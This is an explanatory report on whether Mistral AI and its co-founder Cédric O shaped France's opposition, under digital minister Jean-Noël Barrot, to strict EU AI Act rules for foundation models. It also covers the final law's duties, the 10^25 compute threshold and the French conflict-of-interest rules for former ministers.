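# Jean-Noël Barrot, Mistral AI and the charge of lobbying for French AI champions

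## Barrot's case for French AI companies and the founding of Mistral, to summer 2023

Jean-Noël Barrot, a French economist and politician, was France's digital minister in 2023, when the European Union settled the terms of the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that spring, builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During the negotiations, France and Mistral both argued against strict rules for such models. Cédric O, Mistral's co-founder and public-affairs adviser, had been digital minister until 2022. Senators, campaign groups and journalists alleged that private interests had shaped the French position. The government and O disputed this.

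Barrot's views on AI before Mistral had a product or a public profile are relevant to the lobbying charge. He spoke about AI often in the spring of 2023, and most of his remarks are in the parliamentary record.

### Two digital ministers

Barrot came to politics from business economics. According to the World AI Cannes Festival's speaker biography, *Jean-Noël Barrot*, he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 2013 to 2017 and then at HEC Paris, a business school. He studied, among other subjects, whether public support for businesses works. He sat in the National Assembly for a constituency in Yvelines, west of Paris, from 2017 to 2022. In July 2022 he became minister delegate for the digital transition and telecommunications, a junior post attached to the economy ministry. He kept the digital brief until early 2024, then moved to European affairs, and became foreign minister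 in September 2024.

O had previously held the same portfolio. The fullest official account of his career is the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), which covers his testimony under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. It records that he advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which reviews former ministers' private-sector jobs, had set conditions on his work after government.

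### A start-up with no product and €105 million

Three researchers run Mistral. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, and Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta. École polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) dates the founding to February 2023, while Fortune (2025) and the parliamentary inquiry give April.

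Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* traces the idea for Mistral to the summer of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan, feared that Europe would miss AI as it had missed the internet. He took a two-page document to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, proposing a non-profit AI organisation backed by the French state. After he joined forces with Mensch, Lample and Lacroix, the group dropped the non-profit plan and set up an ordinary company. Samuelian-Werve, his Alan co-founder Charles Gorintin and O became advisers and major shareholders.

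On 13 June 2023 Mistral announced that it had raised €105 million in a seed round, a start-up's first official sale of shares. It was the largest seed round ever recorded in Europe, according to data from the tracking firm Dealroom cited in Taylor (2023), *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*. The company had no product and about a dozen staff, the first of whom had started work only days before. It planned to release a language model in early 2024 and promised an "open-source approach", meaning that outsiders could take its models and build on them.

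Mistral's first funding round combined American private money with French public money. Samuelian-Werve had persuaded Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Californian fund, to lead it. SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* also lists several European funds, the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Niel as investors. *Mistral AI* (Baker, 2023) adds Redpoint, another American fund, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. It also repeats a TechCrunch report that the deal valued the company at about $260 million.

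Barrot congratulated the company the same day. "France has all the cards to bring forth champions of artificial intelligence," he wrote on Twitter, calling the sum a record. In French economic policy, a national champion is a domestic company that the state favours because it expects the company to compete with leading foreign companies.

### The law then in the making

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI by its use, in April 2021. Barrot summarised it for deputies at a hearing on 9 May 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2023). He said the law would ban some uses, such as the mass surveillance of populations. In sensitive fields like health and transport, where faulty software can kill, companies would have to meet transparency and audit requirements before selling a system. In other fields, such as video games, they could use AI freely.

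ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly. It runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can serve many different tasks and which people in 2023 usually called a "foundation model". The same model can draft a joke, a diagnosis or a piece of propaganda, so no single use can determine its developer's duties. Lawmakers could leave the duties with whoever puts the model to a risky use, or place some on the developer, whatever the use.

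Three institutions had a say in that choice. The Commission drafts EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend the draft and must both approve the same final text. Negotiators from all three work out that text in private meetings called trilogues. France has no veto over such a law because the Council decides by weighted majority, but four or more states with over 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it. A French digital minister who finds two or three large allies therefore has real power over the text. When Barrot spoke in May, Parliament was still settling its position. In June it voted to place obligations on the developers of general-purpose models, and the dispute in which France and Mistral took the same side intensified.

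### Dependence as a political danger

Barrot's argument has three steps, which he seldom laid out together and which need different kinds of support. The first is that relying on foreign AI is a political problem as well as a commercial one.

Barrot made two arguments for French AI companies. In an interview with the newspaper La Tribune, published on 16 June 2023, he said that generative AI was bound to spread through the whole economy and society, so it was "unthinkable" to depend on tools in the hands of powerful interests outside Europe (Rolland, 2023, *La tech est la meilleure chance de la France*). His second argument was about culture. At a business club on 17 April, he described AI as a technology for gaining access to knowledge, and argued that ChatGPT rests on the world view of the people who designed it and that French language and culture had to have a place in such tools. This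 wording comes from a summary of the talk by the consultancy Wavestone, *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023), but Barrot made the same point to the National Assembly in June, when he called for tools forged in the French language and culture.

Most of Barrot's views were widely shared. When the Senate debated generative AI on 12 April, senators from the Communists to the far right worried about dependence (Sénat, 2023). Pascal Savoldelli, a Communist, complained that a handful of American firms controlled the industry. The centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly wanted Europe to escape a "dangerous dependence". Stéphane Ravier, on the far right, objected to Silicon Valley's ideological conformity. Pierre-Antoine Levi, another centrist, noted that the EU was proud of having written AI rules in under two years and said he would have preferred a European champion.

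Barrot was making the sovereignty argument in the month Mistral was founded, two months before the company had funding, and politicians who disliked his government were making it too. This is decent evidence against the later charge that Mistral gave him the idea. It is weaker evidence about the following autumn, when the question had narrowed to specific clauses on specific models.

### Building models in Europe

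Besides warning of the danger of dependence, Barrot told the National Assembly that France had an "ardent obligation" to see generative models develop in France and Europe within months. His answer appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, published on 7 June 2023. Some technologists had called that spring for a pause in training powerful AI. Barrot thought they had raised a fair question but that a pause was the wrong answer. "In many respects, we must accelerate," he told the senators, according to the Sénat's verbatim record, *Compte rendu intégral* (2023).

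Barrot cited the national AI strategy of 2018, which had a budget of €1.5 billion, had produced four research institutes and 190 research chairs, and had doubled the number of AI graduates. But he thought France lacked money for the middle stage of a company's life. He told the business club that a French start-up could finance its first steps, but that few European funds were large enough to pay for the growth that follows.

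He relied mainly on private start-ups. In the La Tribune interview, he presented French Tech 2030, a programme for 125 companies that the state classed as strategic. They included Mistral; Wandercraft, which makes a walking exoskeleton for paralysed people; the quantum-computing firm Pasqal; and Qubit Pharmaceuticals, which searches for new cancer drugs. Only 19 per cent of the companies were in digital technology; the largest group, at 38 per cent, worked on the environment and climate. Members got easier access to public investment funds. Officials would also diagnose each company's needs, including regulatory ones, and work within the state to remove obstacles. The government had thus announced a policy of helping selected start-ups with regulatory problems well before anyone accused France of doing so for a single company.

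Barrot moved from "dependence is dangerous" to "we need our own models" with more confidence than the argument supports. He had reminded the Senate of Bloom, an open-source language model built with the help of the French public supercomputer Jean Zay before ChatGPT existed. Bloom suggests that a European model need not belong to a start-up. Others doubt that Europe should compete at this level at all. The French Institute of International Relations, Ifri (2025), calls total technological independence an illusory quest and sees a better opportunity in adapting existing models to the needs of European industry. On that view, a country can rely on foreign models if it uses them well. Barrot's cultural argument is his best answer, because a firm that adapts an American model still starts from whatever its designers put into it, though he did not try to show how large that effect is.

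### Rules that leave room

The third step in Barrot's argument, which later caused trouble, was that regulation must not stop Europe from building. "Should we regulate or not? Obviously we should," he told the Senate. At the business club he maintained that rules and innovation are compatible. His examples included Europe's rules for crypto-assets, which he believed had attracted interest from American firms after the exchange FTX collapsed, and "sandboxes" where companies can temporarily test products without meeting every requirement.

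That spring, Barrot was worried instead about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It dates from well before generative AI, and developers train language models on huge collections of text that include personal data. Italy's privacy authority had blocked ChatGPT partly for this reason. Barrot told the May hearing that it seemed senseless to him to read the GDPR so strictly that it would forbid developing AI in Europe. If Europeans wanted to develop such tools "rather than borrow them from other powers", he said, they had to find a lawful way to use large amounts of data. In June he denied wanting to weaken the GDPR and asked the European privacy authorities to quickly clarify what developers may do.

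Barrot supported the AI Act at this stage. He told the same hearing that the negotiations were taking account of the new questions raised by ChatGPT, and that he hoped lawmakers would strengthen the text to give every guarantee needed for trust. He did not ask for general-purpose models to be exempt, either there or in the Senate. He did speak of a balance between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation, which was vague enough to fit nearly any position on the clauses to come.

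### The risks he named

Barrot also discussed risk at some length in the same speeches. In February 2023 he had asked the national digital ethics committee for an opinion on generative AI, which it delivered that July (CNPEN, 2023). In the Senate he listed matters that the AI Act left open: the carbon footprint of AI, copyright, personal data, and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries who label training data. He acknowledged that some occupations would suffer. At the May hearing he added disinformation, and said that France might need to revise its own law on faked images. He also said he had warned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a meeting in January that artists and journalists who were not paid would stop making their work available for training.

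These are all risks from the way people build or use AI. Barrot said much less about danger from the models' own capabilities. He told the senators that generative AI is a "stochastic parrot" that rearranges existing content with no knowledge of the world. Levi had already suggested, in the same debate, that the minister must have tried an old version of ChatGPT. Someone who shares Barrot's view will find it natural to regulate what people do with a model and will see less reason to regulate the model itself. His later stance on the AI Act fits that belief, though in the spring of 2023 he had not yet drawn that conclusion.

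### A private company as a public asset

The main objection to this is that a start-up belongs to its shareholders. It can sell itself, move, or sign deals with the companies it was meant to rival, and it will press for the rules that suit it. Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist deputy, made a related point in an exchange with Barrot that the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* published on 5 April 2023. He said that AI research was in the hands of private groups with no interest in slowing down. Mistral's early history gave the objection some support. An American fund led its first funding round, and in February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, argued that the partnership put the talk of "sovereign" European AI in doubt. A year later investors were openly speculating about a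 takeover, though Mensch denied that the company was for sale.

In the answer published on 7 June, Barrot said it was out of the question for AI to end up with "powerful private interests" on which Europe would depend. In La Tribune nine days later, he warned of "non-European" interests. A French company that grew strong enough could fit the first description but not the second, so a policy based on fear of private power would have different implications for Mistral than one based on fear of foreign power. It would be unfair to read the two remarks as a change of mind, because they were so close together and the context of both was foreign dominance.

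A defender of Barrot can reply that the realistic alternative to Mistral was an American supplier. According to the La Tribune interview, the world had eleven generative-AI "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, of which ten were American or Canadian and one was Israeli. A company in Paris at least keeps the skills and jobs in Europe. O made the same argument in 2026, when he told the inquiry that without Mistral France would have to work with the big American companies. He argued that foreign capital need not mean foreign control, since Mark Zuckerberg owns about a fifth of Meta and nobody doubts who runs it. He conceded that always raising money abroad leads to too much dependence, and that the profits go to American pensioners.

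This reply justifies wanting Mistral to exist, and perhaps paying for it, but it does not show that the rules Mistral prefers are the rules the public needs. Scarcity makes this problem worse, because the fewer European developers there are, the harder it is for a government to refuse Mistral.

### The generative AI committee

By September 2023 Mistral had a formal place among the government's advisers. On 19 September Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, Barrot's superior, set up a generative AI committee to help adapt the national strategy and inform the government's decisions. The Ministère de la Culture's notice (2023) lists training, investment and suitable regulation as the needs behind it. Monaco Life's *Generative AI* reported that the committee had fifteen members and a six-month deadline.

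The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, led the committee together. The list of members published by the French government includes Joëlle Barral of Google, Yann Le Cun of Meta, Bernard Charlès of the software company Dassault Systèmes and a law professor, Alexandra Bensamoun. It also includes Mensch and O, so two of the fifteen members were co-founders of Mistral, then about five months old. The list identifies Mensch as the founder of Mistral and O as a consultant and former secretary of state. Monaco Life described O the same way, without mentioning Mistral.

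Both American and French companies had seats on the committee, so it did not represent Mistral alone, and governments ordinarily seek advice from people who build the technology. The committee's report also came too late to affect the AI Act, because the co-chairs gave it to the president in March 2024, three months after negotiators in Brussels had reached a deal. But membership gave Mensch and O a recognised channel to the government in the autumn of 2023, while France was deciding what to ask for in the negotiations.

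## How Mistral and France opposed strict rules for AI models, June 2023 to early 2024

### The duties Parliament adopted

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, one day after Mistral announced its seed round. A new Article 28b put duties on anyone who develops a foundation model for the market or pays someone else to develop it. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that companies that only use such a model fell outside the article, though other parts of the Act could still apply if their product counted as high-risk. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called the Article 28b duties perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts.

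In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, summed up the new duties as due diligence. Before release, developers had to check their training data for bias, lower the model's environmental impact and show that they had done everything they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights. These duties applied whether they sold the model alone or inside a product. The law firm Fieldfisher wrote in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that the May draft was so demanding that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market. Other lawyers might have read the draft as less strict, but a company with a dozen staff and no model yet had reason to worry.

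### Lobbying from June to October

At the end of June, about 150 European companies published an open letter against the text. O started the letter with René Obermann, chairman of the aerospace group Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia. The signatories claimed that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

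O had spoken differently about regulation while in government. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him telling a New York technology conference in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a European framework that differed from the American one. He left office six months before ChatGPT appeared, so he cannot have had Parliament's later clauses in mind. But he had been willing to accept a gap between European and American rules, which the letter treated as a danger.

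According to the same group, Mistral's representatives also met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, a little over two months after the company was created. Mensch later told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that he and his co-founders set up Mistral on 28 April 2023, which puts the meeting in about early July. Over the summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and, Vranken wrote, put O in charge of its EU relations.

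President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another French AI start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner shaped France's position on the AI Act. The evidence for this is thin, because the group gives no date for the dinner and does not identify the announcement, which could equally have been about money or law. Polu's post does show that he believed he had the president's attention.

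Much larger companies were lobbying at the same time. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state. By the same group's count, 78 per cent of the meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

### Germany and Aleph Alpha

Germany had its own company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which was founded in Heidelberg in 2019 and built language models for businesses and public bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that between June and November 2023 the company had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat at Meseberg. The German watchdog LobbyControl obtained the company's lobbying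 papers, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should cover applications of AI models but not the models themselves.

In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. After the meeting, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would extend to general-purpose AI. Wissing later told Reuters, as quoted by DailyAI, that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

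Germany's position makes it harder to argue that O alone produced the French one, because the German government, lobbied by a different company, reached the same conclusion in the same months. Each company could still have influenced its own government. France also needed Germany for any realistic chance of blocking the Act in the Council. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, while France and Italy alone have a little over a quarter, well short of the 35 per cent required.

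### Mensch's argument

Mistral's public case came mostly from Mensch. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he told a conference in early October that the company's models were "middleware", almost a programming language. He said the people who build applications on them should make those applications safe. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, he compared a foundation model to an engine and argued that nobody can regulate an engine "devoid of usage". He added that states respond to malware by banning it and strengthening their networks, not by regulating the programming language C, in which it might be written. He concluded that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified changing the regulatory framework.

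This argument has some merit, and it matched the Commission's original approach. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a law that holds them responsible for all of those uses favours companies with large legal departments.

The comparisons are less persuasive. The C programming language does nothing until somebody writes a program in it, whereas a trained model already has abilities and faults, and may be able to write the malware itself. Engines are also an odd choice, because regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft.

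### The case for duties on developers

Mensch's critics started with the companies that build on someone else's model. A small firm might rent a model for its recruitment software and discover that it gives older applicants lower scores. The firm can test its own product, filter the model's answers or stop selling the software. It usually cannot examine the training data or pay to retrain the model, so the fault remains in the model for every other customer.

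Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, made this argument while the negotiations were still open. He wrote that without a thorough assessment of the model, security gaps and discriminatory biases can spread widely into other applications. Rules that cover only uses would also move the costs of compliance and liability from a few large AI developers to thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies. Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* also warned that everyday applications would be regulated while the handful of companies that make the most powerful models would regulate themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) to the claim that no other product faces rules at the level of the model. It replied that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so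 the model is itself a product.

Mistral could answer that it published its models, which let customers with the necessary skill study and adjust them. But anyone can download a published model and misuse it privately, and then there is no application developer to hold responsible. Mensch's division of labour works best when the public uses the model through a respectable company's application.

### The joint paper of November 2023

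By early November, Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, were working on a two-tier compromise. Developers of "high-impact" foundation models would have had stricter duties, including trying to break the model's safeguards before release and undergoing outside audits afterwards. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy rejected it, and Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of Parliament, said that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at best. IAPP reported that France and Germany led the resistance, arguing that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer.

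Eight days later the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a "non-paper", an informal document that diplomats use to set out a position. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

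The mandatory part was a model card, which each developer would publish for each model. It would describe the model's capabilities and limits, including details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check how developers applied the cards and would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements over an observation period and did not correct themselves, a sanction system "could" follow, after an impact assessment.

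Bareis dismissed the scheme as lofty principles with no external check. This was a little harsh, because the paper provided for a body that could look at the model cards. But he was right that the incentive to comply was weak, since a developer that ignored the code would at first have faced nothing worse than bad publicity.

The paper also rejected any two-tier approach, without giving a reason. The governments may have expected their own companies to reach the upper tier, which would help explain why they opposed an approach whose strictest rules would have fallen mainly on American companies and spared a French start-up. A minister who wanted a national champion to rival OpenAI would have had little use for an exemption that applied only while the company stayed small.

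### Where Barrot, Mensch and the paper agreed

The paper and Mensch's statement appeared within days of each other and rely on the same distinction between uses and technology. This is weak evidence of copying, because the distinction was already in the Commission's original design, which the paper praised, and Aleph Alpha was also arguing for it in Berlin.

Mensch and the three governments also differed on substance. Mensch saw no reason to change the regulatory framework, while the governments accepted mandatory documentation, a body to check it and the possibility of penalties later. France therefore accepted slightly more regulation than Mistral's chief executive argued for in public, but its position was still far from Parliament's.

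Barrot's remarks of the previous spring only partly matched the paper. Like the paper, he had treated the Act as a law about uses and wanted it to leave room for European models. But he had also hoped that lawmakers would strengthen the text, whereas by November his government wanted to keep binding rules on the underlying models out of the law, at least at first. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the three countries' position a U-turn. The paper names no minister, so it is evidence of French policy while Barrot held the digital brief, but offers little evidence of his personal part in it.

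Not everyone in France agreed with the position either. In its opinion on the Commission's proposal, the French Senate's European affairs committee had asked for specific obligations on providers of general-purpose AI.

### The December deal and the last holdout

The Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) predicted that the paper would speed up the talks, while Agence Europe thought that a compromise was receding. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that postponing decisions on foundation models might break the deadlock, but that he did not want this. Amnesty International then urged the three states to stop delaying. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened Act would be a "historic failure".

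Spain put forward another compromise the same day. Negotiators began their last session on 6 December. The next day, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a briefing by the German Science Media Center (2023) that the part on foundation models probably rested on Spain's proposal. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, after some 36 hours of talks. The deal contained binding rules for models and a two-tier system, both of which France had opposed.

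The Council still had to approve the text. In *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, Mangin describes France in late January 2024 as leading a group of countries trying to change it. Paris and Berlin wanted to revisit general-purpose AI, and France also had concerns about copyright. The French government was divided. According to a Euractiv report carried by cur.at, the economy ministry criticised the deal, while the culture and interior ministries opposed that stance. The culture ministry wanted to protect rights holders, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for the police.

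France lost any realistic prospect of a blocking minority on 30 January, when Wissing announced that Germany would support the agreement after his liberal party dropped its objections. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. An EU diplomat quoted by Insurance Journal (2024) said that France's support came with "strict conditions": a balance between transparency and business secrecy, and no administrative overload for high-risk systems. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) argues that France had postponed its doubts until implementation rather than overcome them.

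### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties that the final Act puts on providers of all general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation about how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

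Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let others use, modify and share the model. The exemption suited companies that planned to release their models openly, as Mistral did in 2023, but it does not cover models classed as posing a systemic risk.

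*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places further duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law |
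|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for models in the law itself | Yes | Code of conduct, with compulsory model cards | Yes |
| Separate tier for the most powerful models | No | No, opposed outright | Yes |
| Duty to reduce risks | All foundation models | None; cards report test results | Systemic-risk models only |
| Training data | Check quality and bias | Report bias studies | Copyright policy and public summary |
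| Environmental impact | Reduce it | Not mentioned | No duty to reduce it |

The joint paper had some influence on the final law. The governments had wanted a code in place of binding duties. The Act imposes binding duties but lets providers rely on codes of practice to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow a code must prove its compliance in some other way, and the Act has a section on enforcement against model providers.

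Supporters of stricter rules disliked the lower tier. Shortly after the deal, a post on Verfassungsblog (2023), a law blog, argued that the Act should have required adversarial testing and safety layers for all foundation models, because a poorly secured model can give attackers a way into the applications that others build on it.

### The computing threshold

The boundary between the tiers depends mainly on how much computation a model's training used. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

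A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold. If the developer trains a model of the same size on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the extra duties apply, even if the two models have the same design and the same customers.

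Mistral's first model, with about 7 billion parameters, would have had to be trained on some 240 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. In early 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above it. The threshold did not affect Mistral at first but threatened its ambitions, which would explain why France thought it too low.

### What France obtained

Accounts differ on whether France won real concessions in the final weeks. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France dropped its opposition after securing regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. "We have been heard," the economy ministry said. But Akin Gump's *Final EU AI Act Text Gets Crucial Nod from EU Countries* (2024) concluded that France, Germany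 and Italy had failed to win meaningful concessions. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) also said that France had backed down on both the threshold and copyright transparency.

The law's wording supports the sceptics. The threshold stayed at 10^25, and the duty to publish a training summary remained. The Commission must revise the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, so France could later argue for a higher one but had no guarantee of getting it. A recital can guide how officials interpret a duty, but it does not remove the duty.

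France did better measured against Parliament's text of June 2023. Most developers avoided the general obligation to reduce risks, and open-source developers also avoided some of the paperwork. It is hard to say how much of this was due to France. Spain and Parliament were already discussing a lighter regime for smaller models before the joint paper, so the tiers cannot have originated with the paper, though earlier lobbying may have contributed to them. France did not get the law it demanded in November, which would have had no binding rules for foundation models.

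The companies found the final Act tolerable. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called earlier drafts "much worse" in MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still objected to the Act in principle, as premature and too focused on technology, but thought it workable.

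## The conflict-of-interest charge and the government's replies, December 2023 to mid-2024

### The Senate exchange of 20 December 2023

Twelve days after negotiators in Brussels agreed on the AI Act, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly put the conflict-of-interest charge to the government. According to the Sénat's verbatim record, she began with press reports of O's "spectacular" enrichment through his stake in Mistral, a company in which American investors were heavily represented. She said that O and Mistral had used the generative AI committee to sway France's position on the Act, and that the American giants had found in them "their best advocate". She asked how a former minister with shareholders to serve could sit on a committee meant to inform public policy. She added that O and others on the committee were attacking the CNIL, the French data protection authority, for supposedly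 holding back innovation.

Barrot, answering for the government, said that HATVP watches for conflicts of interest among former ministers and that everyone in the chamber knew how rigorous it was. He did not want anyone to think that private interests, whether American technology groups or others, had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to all the parties concerned and had been guided only by the general interest. On sovereignty, he said that he and the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, had taken a position "radically favourable to European innovation" because Europe had to get ahead in AI to escape the American companies' grip. He argued that technological domination comes before economic and political domination.

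Morin-Desailly told Barrot he was defending the indefensible. She said O had not declared his investment in Mistral to HATVP, which had already warned him not to join the IT services group Atos "or any other technology company". She recalled that O, as a minister, had defended the choice of Microsoft to run France's health data platform, and she asked whether Barrot would distance himself from O. The Senate then moved on to the next question.

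Barrot's appeal to HATVP did not answer her main point. HATVP has no say over who sits on a government committee such as this one, which the prime minister had set up. Barrot did not defend the appointment on its merits, though he could have, since a committee on AI policy has some use for someone who knows both ministries and start-ups.

His claim to have heard all sides is difficult to check because he named none of them. However, HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a technology company's blog post, reports that about 80 cultural-sector unions and organisations had written to the government to object to its position on the Act.

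Morin-Desailly had combined four claims that need different evidence: that O had a private interest, that he broke the rules for former ministers, that Mistral had privileged access, and that the company decided what France asked for.

### Breton's criticism and the value of O's shares

Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the AI Act, had discussed Mistral's lobbying in late November at a meeting of start-ups and investors in Marseille. According to HyScaler, he accepted that the company was entitled to lobby but said it was defending its own business, not the public interest. He contrasted it with Kyutai, a new AI laboratory that he praised for serving the common good. Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt had put money into both, but Kyutai is a non-profit, while Mistral's investors expect a return.

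Breton was not a neutral observer. His staff had drafted the Act that Mistral was trying to change, and he had gone from the French economy ministry into business, where he ran Atos until 2019. But his point about Mistral was ordinary, and the company's defenders did not really dispute it. An anonymous public affairs manager at another French technology firm conceded that Mistral served private interests but said the public could use its work as freely as Kyutai's.

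Mensch had already defended his position on the merits, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. O defended himself as consistent, telling the Assemblée nationale's inquiry in 2026 that his positions had not changed "one iota". Even if both men were sincere, O still owned part of a company that stood to gain if his view prevailed, and outsiders cannot tell how much such an interest affects a person's judgement. French law allows for this by defining a conflict of interest as a situation that could influence, "or appear to influence", the impartial exercise of a function. Holding shares in an AI company while sitting on the government's AI committee fits that description reasonably well.

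The size of his interest is less certain. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that O's Mistral shares "have reportedly earned him 23 million euros", but it named no source for the figure. Mistral was not listed on a stock exchange, so O could have turned his shares into cash only by selling them privately, and the group mentioned no sale. The figure is more likely a paper value, calculated from the price that new investors had paid. Each new funding round gives the founders' existing shares a new price, and Jacobin (2024), an American socialist magazine, reported that Mistral and Aleph Alpha together raised more than €500 million in 2023. If O still held his shares, he had more reason to care about rules that might hurt the company, because the shares could still lose value.

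The French state had money in Mistral too. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that Bpifrance also joined the second funding round and kept the size of both investments confidential. This makes Barrot's contrast between particular interests and the national interest less clear-cut than he suggested, because the state and O would both gain if Mistral's value rose. The state's stake also gave the government its own reason to protect the company, whether or not O ever spoke to a minister.

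### What HATVP forbade

Moves like O's are common in France. Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, reported on a sample of 528 people who had moved between public office and business from January 2022 to January 2025.

A former minister must ask HATVP for approval before starting paid work in a company within three years of leaving office. The authority can approve the plan, approve it with binding conditions, or refuse it. It first assesses whether the job would create a risk of a criminal offence, but does not decide whether anyone has committed one. A former minister faces up to three years in prison and a €200,000 fine for working for, advising or investing in a company that he supervised, signed contracts with or gave official opinions on during the previous three years. HATVP then considers whether the job would threaten the independence of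 the administration.

O applied as he was leaving government in May 2022. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved his plan for a consulting company, on conditions. Until 20 May 2025, he could not sell services to the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approach them for any purpose, including lobbying. He also could not approach ministers still in office who had served alongside him, or certain listed former ministerial aides who still held public posts. For each of those people, the ban lasted three years from the end of their working relationship.

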